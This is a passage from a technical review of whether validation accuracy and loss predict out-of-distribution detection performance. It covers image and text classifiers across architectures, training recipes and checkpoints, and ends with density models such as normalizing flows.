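One reason for caution about these figures is that the classifiers were not all tested on the same classes at each difficulty level. Most OOD classes appear at every level for at least one classifier, so level 5 for one network may contain different classes from level 5 for another. Galil and colleagues argue that this is fairer than a fixed test, which may contain the classes that are hard for one particular network. They also show that if network A does better on its own hardest classes than network B does on its own, A must also do better than B on B's hardest classes.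 This result defines the hardest classes as those with the highest average confidence, and it covers only the easiest and hardest levels. At the levels in between, a high AUROC means that a network does well on classes that are moderately difficult for that network, but the lesion developers need to know which network does better on the same unknown conditions.

The other reason is that some of the classifiers had probably seen the "unknown" classes before. The OOD classes in this study come from ImageNet-21k, and developers often pre-train a network on ImageNet-21k before training it on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Galil and colleagues found that such pre-training improves detection, especially at the easy levels. If it also raises accuracy, as developers intend, it would strengthen the correlation between accuracy and detection for a reason that does not apply to truly unknown classes. Vaze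 and colleagues noticed the same problem with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer did not fit their trend, but it had been pre-trained on some of the unknown classes.

However, pre-training does not fully explain the differences between models. Galil and colleagues found that a group of vision transformers detected unknown classes better than all the other networks they tested, and at least one of the training recipes in that group used no pre-training.

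### Why the correlation falls among the best models

Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only .34 to .43. A correlation falls when the candidates are more alike, even if the underlying relationship stays the same, an effect statisticians call range restriction. The low correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy stops mattering once a network is good enough.

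To see how it works, let x be accuracy and y be AUROC, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over all the models. Suppose that y = rx + e, where r is the correlation and e is scatter with variance 1 − r² that is unrelated to accuracy. Now keep only models whose accuracies have a smaller standard deviation u. The slope and the scatter are unchanged, but the part of the variance in y that comes from accuracy shrinks from r² to r²u². The new correlation is

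r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.4, r′ is 0.28/0.767, or about .37.

Galil and colleagues observed almost exactly this. If accuracies followed a bell curve, the standard deviation among the top fifth of models would be about 0.47 times that of the whole pool. The formula would then reduce correlations of .60 and .73 to .33 and .45, close to the observed range of .34 to .43. The match is partly luck, because the formula is for Pearson correlations and real accuracies do not follow a bell curve. Still, the weaker correlations could arise without accuracy becoming less relevant for good models.

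A correlation of r = 0.7 between validation accuracy and detection performance is not very reassuring for a developer, whose candidates usually have similar accuracies. If the scatter is normally distributed, the more accurate of two networks is also the better detector about 92% of the time when their accuracies are two standard deviations apart, 76% at one standard deviation, and 53%, close to chance, at a tenth of a standard deviation.

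Another ID metric, the AUROC for separating a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones, did better among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers. This AUROC is the probability that a random correctly classified image gets higher confidence than a random misclassified one, and a developer can compute it from labelled validation images. Its correlation with OOD detection was .4 to .5 over all the classifiers, but .54 to .77 among the most accurate fifth.

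One possible explanation is that this metric is hard to compare between networks of very different accuracy. A weak network makes many mistakes on easy images, while a strong one errs mostly on difficult or ambiguous images, so the metric tests them on different problems. The comparison is fairer among networks of similar accuracy.

But CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, is a notable exception. It can classify images by comparing them with the names of the classes. The best version of CLIP outperformed 96% of the other models at detecting unknown classes, but it was worse than those models at separating its right predictions from its wrong ones. When Galil and colleagues applied a softmax or trained a new final layer for CLIP, it became much better at separating them, but its OOD detection became mediocre.

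### Fifty-six recipes for one architecture

The networks in both of these comparisons differ in many ways at once, including size, architecture and training data. Krumpl and colleagues therefore kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training set (ImageNet) fixed and varied only the training recipe. Of their 56 networks, one used the original recipe, 15 used adversarial training, 22 used different alterations of the training images, seven first learned features without labels or by comparing images, ten used recent recipes designed for high accuracy, and one had frozen random filters. None was trained on other image collections, which rules out the pre-training problem.

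Their eight OOD test sets fall into four categories. The near-OOD images show objects similar to ImageNet's, and the far-OOD images include plants, animals and textures from other collections. The "extreme" images are handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the synthetic images imitate problems such as sensor failures.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was .38 for networks with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original recipe. It was −.08 for networks above that point and .04 over all 56 networks. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall. They found the same pattern in all four OOD categories and when they used FPR95 instead of AUROC.

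The rise comes largely from adversarial training. In one series of ten networks, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2% and the average AUROC from 88.9% to 74.5% as the permitted alterations became stronger. A developer would not need a proxy to avoid the worst networks in this series.

Range restriction cannot explain the fall. In the formula, r′ always has the same sign as r, so restricting the range can weaken a positive correlation but not make it negative. However, a coefficient of −.08 is so close to zero that it could indicate no relationship.

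The small coefficient understates the fall. Krumpl and colleagues pooled the results of all detectors and types of OOD data, so each network contributes many points. Most of the spread among these points is unrelated to differences between networks, which weakens the correlation. If each network counts once, with the average AUROC they list for it, the correlation is about .75 up to the original recipe's accuracy and about −.55 above it.

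A different collection of networks could give a weaker or stronger reversal than this figure. Ten of the 27 networks at or above the original accuracy come from the recent high-accuracy recipes, and some recipes share components.

In the list of averages, the most accurate network (80.92%) has an average AUROC of 74.3%, the second lowest of all 56. It was trained with the second recipe from the software library TorchVision. The AugMix network has the highest average AUROC, 89.7%, so choosing by accuracy has a selection regret of about 15 points. Choosing at random would have an expected regret of only about 5 points, since the average over all the networks is about 85%.

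Accuracy was more useful for ruling out poor networks. All eight networks with an accuracy below 70% had an average AUROC below 85%, whereas most of those with an accuracy between 75% and 78% had an average AUROC above 87%. A developer could reasonably use accuracy to discard clearly inferior networks and then ignore it when choosing among the rest.

### The choice of detector

These averages cover 21 detectors, but a developer will normally use one, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the shape of the relationship depends on the detector. Up to the original accuracy, the rise is steep for maximum softmax probability and modest for the distance to the nearest neighbours. Above it, the fall is pronounced for ReAct, which clips unusually high internal activations, and for SCALE, which rescales them. The fall is negligible for GRAM, which compares feature statistics at many layers of the network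 with those of the training images, and one detector showed no fall.

They also divided the variance in AUROC among its possible causes:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Category of OOD data | 34.2% |
| Combination of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Combination of detector and OOD category | 5.3% |
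| Combination of network and OOD category | 3.4% |
| Remainder | 10.6% |

Accuracy does not depend on the detector, so it cannot reflect the interaction between network and detector. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD data, on which most detectors do poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

The adjustable detectors were retuned for every network using some OOD images, so unsuitable settings alone do not explain the fall at high accuracy. A developer without OOD images would probably use the default settings, which researchers typically chose for conventionally trained networks, so the results for a modern training recipe could be even worse than those in the study.

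### Right and wrong predictions

Accuracy can affect the AUROC directly, through the ID images that the network misclassifies. If a is the share of ID images that the network classifies correctly, then

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct vs. OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect vs. OOD).

This identity is exact because the AUROC is an average over pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and the ID image in each pair is classified either correctly or incorrectly. Detectors based on confidence tend to give misclassified images low scores, so these images are easily mistaken for OOD. Having fewer of them raises the AUROC even if the scores of OOD images stay the same.

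Krumpl and colleagues measured the parts separately, following the earlier study of label noise that had suggested this explanation:

| Detector | Correct ID vs. OOD | Incorrect ID vs. OOD | Correct vs. incorrect ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

For maximum softmax probability, the two parts differ by 23 points, so if both stay fixed, each additional percentage point of accuracy adds 0.23 points to the AUROC. Going from 55% to 76% accuracy adds almost 5 points, a substantial part of the differences in a wide comparison of strong and weak networks. Going from 76% to 81% adds just over 1 point. For KNN, each point of accuracy adds only 0.05 points, and for GRAM it adds nothing.

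This helps explain why the earlier studies found clear positive correlations. Vaze et al. and Galil et al. relied mainly on maximum softmax probability, the detector in this table that benefits most from accuracy, and their networks covered a wide range of accuracies. Higher accuracy does directly improve detection, but among modern networks the improvement is small compared with the 15-point gap between the AugMix and TorchVision networks.

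However, detectors do more than pick out the classifier's mistakes. Across networks and detectors, the AUROC for correctly classified images and the AUROC for incorrectly classified ones correlate at .87, and both show the same rise and fall. Something about the training recipe affects OOD detection whether or not the network classifies the ID images correctly.

The last column of the table is the metric that did best among Galil and colleagues' most accurate classifiers. It is a poor way to choose between detectors, because it would rank maximum softmax probability above KNN and KNN above GRAM. At an accuracy of 75%, the identity gives the reverse order, with overall AUROCs of about 85.0% for maximum softmax probability, 87.8% for KNN and 89.7% for GRAM. The metric also can't help with choosing a network for GRAM, because GRAM's scores are almost unrelated to whether the classifier is right.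 It seems useful only for comparing networks whose detector is based on confidence.

### How a better recipe can produce a worse detector

To find out why high accuracy can come with poor detection, Krumpl and colleagues compared the original network with three more accurate ones, trained with MixUp, CutMix and the TorchVision recipe. MixUp blends two images and divides the label between their classes. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label similarly. The TorchVision recipe combines both with label smoothing and other changes.

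All three recipes discourage the network from committing fully to one class. This improves classification, but it also narrows the range of the logits, so that ID and OOD images overlap more. The internal features become more compressed too, and in the TorchVision network far more of them are close to zero. The effect on FPR95 was large when the OOD images were photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist:

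| Recipe | ID accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Here accuracy ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their OOD detection performance. ReAct's performance drops most because it clips the highest activations, which helps only when activations follow a pattern found in conventionally trained networks. In those networks, the average activation of each unit is nearly constant for ID images but lower and more variable for OOD images. The newer recipes gradually change this pattern, until ReAct goes from much better than the largest logit to worse. Detectors that use distances or richer statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, depend less on the size of individual activations, and their performance drops less.

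Researchers usually develop detectors on the original ResNet-50, and Krumpl and colleagues found that several, including ReAct and SCALE, perform at or near their best on it. AUROC may therefore also decline above 76.19% partly because the newer networks differ from the one the detectors were designed for. If so, detectors designed for modern recipes could move the peak. This explanation is compatible with the first, and both imply that a developer should judge the recipe and the detector together.

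Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, independently tested MixUp on a smaller dataset, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. MixUp raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the average AUROC on six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 87.8% for maximum softmax probability and from 94.4% to 86.6% for the largest logit.

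The same recipe did no harm when the OOD images were withheld classes from datasets similar to the training data. The average AUROC for the largest logit in those tests was 90.7% with MixUp and 90.3% without it. This may explain why Vaze and colleagues, who used withheld classes and some similar training improvements, got results so favourable to accuracy. A developer who tests a recipe on withheld classes could therefore miss that it makes other unfamiliar images harder to detect. Krumpl and colleagues did find a fall on their near-OOD data, so withheld classes are not a reliable exception.

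### A reported negative correlation, and other architectures

Krumpl and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues as an earlier report of a negative correlation. Wang and colleagues state that ID accuracy and OOD detection are positively related on small datasets and negatively related on large ones, but they compare only three training methods, too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Outlier Exposure, one of the three methods, is also a poor test of accuracy as a proxy because it trains the classifier on additional images that serve as examples of OOD data. Wang and colleagues show that its success depends on how closely those images resemble the OOD test images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2% and raised the AUROC for the largest logit from 94.4% to 98.6%. The third method had an accuracy of 91.0% and an AUROC of 95.1%. The most accurate of the three networks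 was therefore the worst detector, even though CIFAR-10 is a small dataset, where the relationship is supposed to be positive.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the reports conflict because they cover different parts of one curve, which rises among weaker networks and falls among highly optimised ones. This explanation fits their own 56 networks well. It accounts less convincingly for Wang and colleagues' results, since using outlier images could produce a correlation of either sign.

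It is also uncertain how far the curve extends beyond ResNet-50. To check this, Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers of the same size, each trained only on ImageNet but with a different recipe. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but did not detect OOD images better. Again, KNN and GRAM performed well, while detectors that reshape activations did much worse. Four networks are enough to show that higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection in another architecture, but too few to estimate a correlation or locate a peak. Galil and colleagues found that some vision transformers were the best detectors of all, but this does not settle the question either, because they used different detectors and OOD images, and some of their transformers had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

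## Single training runs: detection changes while validation metrics stand still

A developer who has settled on an architecture and training recipe still has to choose a checkpoint. Correlations across different networks help little with this choice, because checkpoints from the later part of a run usually have almost the same validation accuracy. Studies that measured OOD detection at successive checkpoints found that detection can change considerably during this period, often for the worse.

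### Text classifiers that have stopped improving

The clearest example of a flat proxy comes from *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022). They trained three pretrained language networks, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, further to classify texts. The ID data came from one of four datasets: reviews labelled positive or negative (SST2 and IMDB), newsgroup posts labelled by topic (20 Newsgroups) and questions labelled by type (TREC). The OOD texts came from the other three datasets and four further collections. Most of these ID and OOD pairs involve new classes, but SST2 and IMDB share two labels, so that pair tests a covariate shift.

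Each classifier trained for 20,000 steps of 32 texts, with three random seeds. Colombo and colleagues saved checkpoints after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps and tested four detectors on them:

- Maximum softmax probability.
- The energy score, log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is high when at least one logit is high. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.07, and logits of 2, 1 and 1 give 2.55.
- The Mahalanobis distance from a text's features to the average features of its predicted class, adjusted for how the features vary together.
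- TRUSTED, their own method, which averages the features over all layers and scores how central a text is among the training texts of its predicted class.

The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and the validation loss did not rise over the remaining 17,000. Accuracy settled after about 2,000 steps on three of the datasets and after about 6,000 on the newsgroup posts. But detection got worse with longer training for every combination of network and detector except the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. On SST2, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance varied by up to 10 points between checkpoints. FPR95, which Colombo and colleagues compute with OOD texts as the positive class, changed more than AUROC.

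Validation accuracy could hardly have shown a difference between these checkpoints, because the SST2 validation set has only 872 texts. At 93% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 points.

Colombo and colleagues recommend early stopping. This usually means ending training when the validation loss begins to rise, but the loss never rose here. A developer could instead take the earliest checkpoint at which the loss has levelled off. This rule needs no OOD data, and it would probably have given better detection than the last checkpoint in most of these experiments. Because the loss stays roughly flat from that checkpoint on, choosing the earliest one relies on the general observation that detection declines after convergence.

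The rule also has to be based on the loss rather than the number of steps. In 20,000 steps, a classifier goes through SST2 about 9.5 times but the much smaller TREC about 130 times. After 1,000 steps, the SST2 classifier has trained on less than half of its texts, while the TREC classifier has trained on all of its texts more than six times.

These networks date from 2018 and 2019 and are small by current standards. The experiment shows that detection can get worse while validation loss stays flat, but current language models may not behave the same way.

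### Why the best checkpoint depends on the detector

Because the Mahalanobis distance was an exception on RoBERTa, it outperformed TRUSTED on that network after 10,000 steps, although TRUSTED was better on average. The best detector and the best checkpoint therefore depended on each other.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this dependence with two toy datasets. Each has two known classes of points in a plane, and a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier both reach 100% test accuracy. In one dataset, the OOD points lie far from the boundary between the classes and far from all ID points. The linear classifier is more confident about them than about ID points, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the other dataset, the OOD points lie near the boundary,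 next to a few stray ID points, and the AUROC is 100% for maximum softmax probability and 32.5% for distance.

Further training can move unfamiliar inputs closer to the boundary or farther from the known classes without changing accuracy, and the two kinds of detector will respond differently.

The amount of training data can also change which detector is best. Tajwar and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and can also slightly alter the input. They tested both on 16 pairs of ID and OOD image datasets without tuning on OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance did better on 12 pairs when the networks were trained on the full training sets, but on only three when they were trained on a tenth of the images. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to how hard it is to estimate the way features vary together from few examples.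 However, the networks with less data also trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 200, so seeing each image five times as often could also have contributed to the change.

### Image classifiers whose accuracy improves while detection declines

On images, the proxy can also improve while detection gets worse. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, trained a DenseNet-101 network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and measured the FPR95 of the energy score throughout, on three OOD datasets. Detection was best around epoch 60 and then got worse. Test accuracy and test loss kept improving until the end, so selecting by either would have led to a later, worse checkpoint. They also found better detection at an intermediate stage than at the end with four learning-rate schedules, with a second architecture (WideResNet) and on CIFAR-100.

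The loss can mislead partly because it falls when a classifier becomes more confident in its correct predictions. Doubling all the logits of a two-class classifier lowers the average loss on correctly classified images. If the correct logit led by 2 before doubling, for example, the loss for that image falls from 0.13 to 0.02. But the order of all inputs by maximum softmax probability stays the same, and so does the AUROC. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network became more confident about both ID and OOD images after epoch 60, and their scores overlapped more.

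Zhu and colleagues also tested early stopping based on accuracy:

| Network and detector | AUROC, usual training | AUROC, early stopping | FPR95, usual training | FPR95, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ODIN | 91.7% | 92.1% | 40.7% | 38.9% |
| DenseNet, energy | 92.7% | 92.8% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| WideResNet, ODIN | 86.2% | 83.8% | 60.1% | 65.1% |
| WideResNet, energy | 87.7% | 88.1% | 58.5% | 67.6% |

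Early stopping slightly improved detection for DenseNet but mostly harmed it for WideResNet, where FPR95 with the energy score rose by 9 points. Accuracy hardly changed. DenseNet classified two more images out of 10,000 correctly (93.69% instead of 93.67%), and WideResNet classified 13 more. Accuracy was still rising slowly late in training, so early stopping would not be expected to select a checkpoint near epoch 60.

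Planning a shorter run is not equivalent. Under the main schedule, the learning rate is still about a third of its initial value at epoch 60. A run planned for 60 epochs would reduce it almost to zero by then, so its last checkpoint could resemble the end of the longer run more than the middle.

### Steady decline or random swings

An earlier checkpoint with better detection is weak evidence of a decline, because the best of many checkpoints will nearly always beat the last one by luck. If the AUROC varies randomly and independently around a constant level, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 checkpoints will on average be 2.5 points above that level.

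Such swings do occur. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, followed a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of scenes from the LSUN dataset as OOD data, and describe three phases:

| Phase | Error on ID test images | AUROC | Accuracy as a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Falls | Rises | Points the right way |
| Middle, with training error near zero | Still falls | Falls | Reversed |
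| Late | Stable | Swings sharply | Flat |

Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints can differ greatly in detection performance. Cheng and colleagues also found that small random changes to the final weights were enough to make the AUROC vary sharply. Switching to ODIN or the energy score did not remove the swings.

Over their five repeated runs, the final accuracy was 94.98% with a spread of ±0.11 points. The AUROC of the energy score, averaged over six OOD datasets, was 92.24% with a spread of ±1.02 points, about nine times as large. For maximum softmax probability, the AUROC spread was only ±0.26 points. These figures also include differences between runs, so they do not measure the swings within a single run exactly, but they suggest that a developer who uses the energy score should not read much into a 1-point AUROC gap between two checkpoints.

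The decline in the text classifiers is too large and too consistent to be mainly noise. If the variation were random and independent, the best and worst of six checkpoints would differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so a typical gap of 10 points would require a standard deviation of about 4 points. Random variation would also not make nearly every combination of network and detector get worse. For the image classifiers, the evidence of a real decline comes from repeated runs by Zhu and colleagues and from a similar middle phase that Cheng and colleagues found with another architecture.

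### What a network learns late in training

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical training images, which networks tend to learn after typical ones. At epoch 60, the images that the CIFAR-10 network still misclassified often looked unusual for their class. Learning them improves classification, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it also makes the network's features more diverse and its predictions on unfamiliar images more confident.

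To test this, they continued training the epoch-60 network on small sets of either typical or atypical images. The network already classified all the typical images correctly, but at most 17% of the atypical ones. Across two architectures, two datasets and three set sizes, training on typical images gave a higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, with differences of at most 5.3 points.

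This supports the explanation but does not establish it. When trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images, the DenseNet had an AUROC of 82.9% with typical images and 81.5% with atypical ones, both far below the fully trained network's 92.1%. Training on so few images evidently lowered AUROC much more than the choice between typical and atypical ones did. Misclassified images also cause larger changes to a network's weights, which could harm detection even if the images were not atypical.

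Cheng and colleagues give a related explanation, that networks which continue to train after reaching almost zero training error pick up features that familiar and unfamiliar images have in common. They illustrate it with a linear model. Each input has one special feature, x₁, with an average of +1 or −1 for the two known classes and 0 for OOD inputs. It also has d common features, with averages of +η or −η in ID and OOD data alike. All features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier for the two known classes uses the sign of

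f(x) = x₁ + η (x₂ + … + x_{d+1}),

and the detector accepts an input as ID if |f(x)| is above a threshold. With η = 0.01, the model has these accuracies and AUROCs:

| Number of common features, d | ID accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 66.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 61.3% |

A moderate number of common features improves both accuracy and OOD detection. Adding many more keeps improving accuracy, but it also pushes OOD inputs far from zero, which makes them harder to distinguish from ID inputs. Within a single simple model, accuracy is therefore a useful proxy for detection only up to a point, after which higher accuracy goes with worse detection.

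The decline looks much steeper in the analysis by Cheng and colleagues because they keep the threshold fixed. With a threshold of 1, for example, the share of OOD inputs accepted rises from 32% with no common features to 96% with 50,000. But the share of ID inputs accepted also rises, from 52% to 98%, so a developer would raise the threshold.

The model does not include training time, so it explains the middle phase only if training longer has a similar effect to adding common features. An experiment on network size fits the model more directly. When Cheng and colleagues made a WideResNet wider, its test accuracy rose steadily, while its AUROC rose and then fell.

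Accuracy should be more informative when many training labels are wrong. Learning an atypical but correctly labelled image tends to improve accuracy, but memorising wrong labels makes a network misclassify other images too. Its accuracy on correctly labelled validation images then falls along with detection. In the study of label noise that Krumpl and colleagues followed, accuracy and OOD detection fell together, and early stopping usually helped both.

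Misclassified ID images directly lower the AUROC, which explains part of the link. At the rate found for maximum softmax probability on ImageNet, 0.23 points of AUROC per point of accuracy, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% would lower the AUROC by about 3.5 points. A developer with unreliable labels therefore has a better reason to stop training at the highest validation accuracy than one with clean labels.

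### Returning a trained network to an earlier stage

Unleashing Mask, the method proposed by Zhu and colleagues, tries to restore a fully trained network's ability to detect out-of-distribution data to its better level from the middle of training. It first switches off a small, random share of the weights. This causes the network to misclassify atypical images in particular, and its average loss on the training data rises to some value L. The method then restores the weights and fine-tunes the network to minimise |loss − L|, which raises the training loss when it is below L and lowers it when it is above. The network thus settles at the loss of a less thoroughly trained one.

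For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, this reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 42.7% to 33.3% and raised the AUROC from 92.1% to 93.7%. For WideResNet, FPR95 fell from 58.5% to 40.4%. Choosing the best checkpoint would probably yield smaller gains, because Zhu and colleagues report that the method also outperformed the best stage of ordinary training.

The fine-tuning needs only ID data, but Zhu and colleagues used substitute OOD data to choose L. They set L through the share of weights to switch off, and tuned that share on TinyImageNet images for the CIFAR networks and on SVHN house numbers for an ImageNet network. The main tests for each network did not include the images used to tune its share. A range of shares improved on ordinary training, so the exact value may not matter much for a given dataset.

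It would be hard to set L by a general rule, however, since it was 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 1.20 for CIFAR-100. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 90% (e^−0.10) and 30% (e^−1.20) for the correct class. On CIFAR-100, the method lowered DenseNet's accuracy from 74.9% to 64.6%. FPR95 improved by 4 points, but AUROC barely changed, going from 76.3% to 76.2%.

A variant avoids the loss of accuracy by learning a removable mask over the weights, so that the masked network detects OOD images and the original network classifies the rest. Developers could similarly use an early checkpoint for detection and the last one for classification. This would roughly double the computation for each image, and they would still have to choose the early checkpoint.

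### Comparing networks and comparing stages

These results seem to contradict the positive correlations that Galil and colleagues and others found between accuracy and detection. Zhu and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing comparisons between different models from comparisons between stages of one model. Their own results on CIFAR-10 show both patterns:

| Network | ID accuracy | AUROC, energy score |
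|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, fully trained | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet, after Unleashing Mask | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| WideResNet, fully trained | 93.9% | 87.7% |
| WideResNet, after Unleashing Mask | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The more accurate network is also the better detector when comparing the two fully trained networks or the two adjusted ones, but within each architecture the less accurate version detects better. With only two architectures, whose accuracies differ by less than 0.2 points, these results can only illustrate the difference between comparing across architectures and comparing within one.

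The text experiment provides somewhat better evidence. Averaged over the four ID datasets, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 94.6%, BERT 93.5% and DistilBERT 92.8%. Their AUROCs for maximum softmax probability, averaged over checkpoints and datasets, followed the same order (91.4%, 89.6% and 88.2%). Yet within each network, longer training made this detector worse. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance did not follow accuracy even between networks. It was highest on BERT (95.9%), followed by DistilBERT (94.1%) and RoBERTa (91.7%).

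The two patterns are compatible because accuracy varies across networks for different reasons than it does within a single run. A better architecture or better pretraining can improve a network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Late in a single run, both are fixed, and further gains in accuracy may come largely from memorising difficult examples. A correlation across networks therefore gives no reason to choose the most accurate checkpoint of one network. Even across networks, the correlation is not always positive, as Krumpl and colleagues found among the more accurate training recipes.

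### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

Weight averaging is a way to avoid betting on a single late checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues start at some epoch and, after each further epoch, update a running average of the network's weights. With θ_n for the weights of the nth checkpoint since the start, the average is

θ̄_n = [(n − 1)/n] θ̄_{n−1} + (1/n) θ_n.

They call this an exponential moving average, but the formula gives every checkpoint the same weight. The fortieth checkpoint, for example, moves the average by only a fortieth of the distance between the two, so random movements of the weights largely cancel out. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more computation than running an ordinary one. In their experiments, the averaged network's AUROC was much steadier from epoch to epoch, and small changes to its weights affected detection less.

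However, averaging does not remove a steady decline. The averaged network's AUROC also fell during training, so Cheng and colleagues combine averaging with pruning. They train the network, remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training and repeat the process nine times, which leaves about 13% of the weights.

On CIFAR-10, pruning alone raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 91.6% to 92.9% for ResNet-18 and from 91.2% to 93.4% for a WideResNet. Averaging added another 0.4 and 0.6 points, so its main advantage is reliability rather than a higher expected AUROC. The pruned and averaged networks were within 0.3 points of the original ones in accuracy, so little of the improvement would again have been visible from accuracy.

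Both techniques have settings that the developer must choose. The AUROC rises and then falls as more weights are removed, and a developer without OOD data cannot see where it peaks. Averaging requires a starting epoch. Starting when the validation loss levels off is reasonable and needs only ID data, but if detection then declines, longer training adds more of the weaker checkpoints to the average.

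## Density models: does a better likelihood mean better detection?

A classifier's accuracy and loss measure how well it labels images, which is only indirectly related to the detector score. A density model's validation loss is more directly related, because the score is the log-density itself and the loss is based on it. But the loss doesn't include the density of OOD data, which also affects the likelihood gap. In experiments, a falling validation loss usually goes with better detection while the model is still learning the rough shape of the data. After that, detection can improve, stay the same or get much worse.

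### The two terms of a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps each input x to a point z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions, d. Training adjusts f so that the transformed data follow a simple base distribution q, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-density of an input is then

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) contains the partial derivatives of f at x.

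The first term, −(d/2) log(2π) − |z|²/2, measures how close the transformed point z is to the centre of the Gaussian. The second, the log-determinant, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching raises the log-determinant but also moves points away from the centre, which lowers the first term. In one dimension, if f doubles every number, the point x = 0.5 moves to z = 1. The first term is then −1.42, the log-determinant is log 2 = 0.69, and the log-density is their sum, −0.73.

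Training nearly fixes the base term on ID data. If the flow can rescale its outputs, the training loss is lowest when |z|² averages d, because a larger average lowers the base term by more than it raises the log-determinant, and a smaller average lowers the log-determinant by more than it raises the base term. The base term then averages −(d/2)(log 2π + 1), which is −726 nats for 512 features. Once a flow reaches this point, further improvements in the training loss come almost entirely from the log-determinant.

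OOD data are under no such constraint, so their two terms can move in opposite directions. Suppose further training changes the averages like this (the numbers are invented):

| Checkpoint | ID base term | ID log-determinant | ID log-density | OOD base term | OOD log-determinant | OOD log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | −726 | 926 | 200 | −800 | 890 | 90 |
| Later | −726 | 956 | 230 | −860 | 1,080 | 220 |

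The validation loss improves by 30 nats, but the gap between ID and OOD data shrinks from 110 nats to 10. The base term alone now separates them by 134 nats, up from 74, but the log-determinant more than cancels this improvement because the flow now stretches the space around OOD inputs much more than around ID inputs.

### Why flows trained on photographs prefer house numbers

Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give a higher density to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 8.3% on this pair, both for the flow Glow and for PixelCNN++, a density model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones.

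Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the failure to the way common flows work. A coupling layer splits the input into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b by

(b + t(a)) × exp(s(a)),

where a small network computes t and s from a. The log-determinant of the layer is simply the sum of the values of s. Large values of s therefore raise the density, but they also magnify b + t(a) and push the result away from the centre of the Gaussian. The flow can afford a large s only where −t(a) is a good prediction of b. An image thus gets a high density whenever the layers can predict some of its pixels from the others.

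A flow's likelihood favours simple images, whatever they show. Suppose a flow predicts the pixel values of typical photographs with an error of 0.1 and multiplies the errors by 10. Each value then contributes −0.92 − 0.50 + 2.30 = 0.88 nats. If images of house numbers are smoother and the error is only 0.05, each value contributes −0.92 − 0.13 + 2.30, or about 1.26 nats. Over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, the difference of 0.375 nats per value makes the house number's log-likelihood more than 1,100 nats higher.

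Kirichenko and colleagues examined the intermediate layers of a flow trained on pictures of clothing and found that the flow also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. One reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in any image. The other is that the layers become coordinated during training. When each layer had to predict one half of an image from the other half, the first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. This also worked for digits, although the training data contained none.

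The flows had the capacity to tell the datasets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained them to give high density to one dataset and low density to another. But ordinary training does not favor such a solution.

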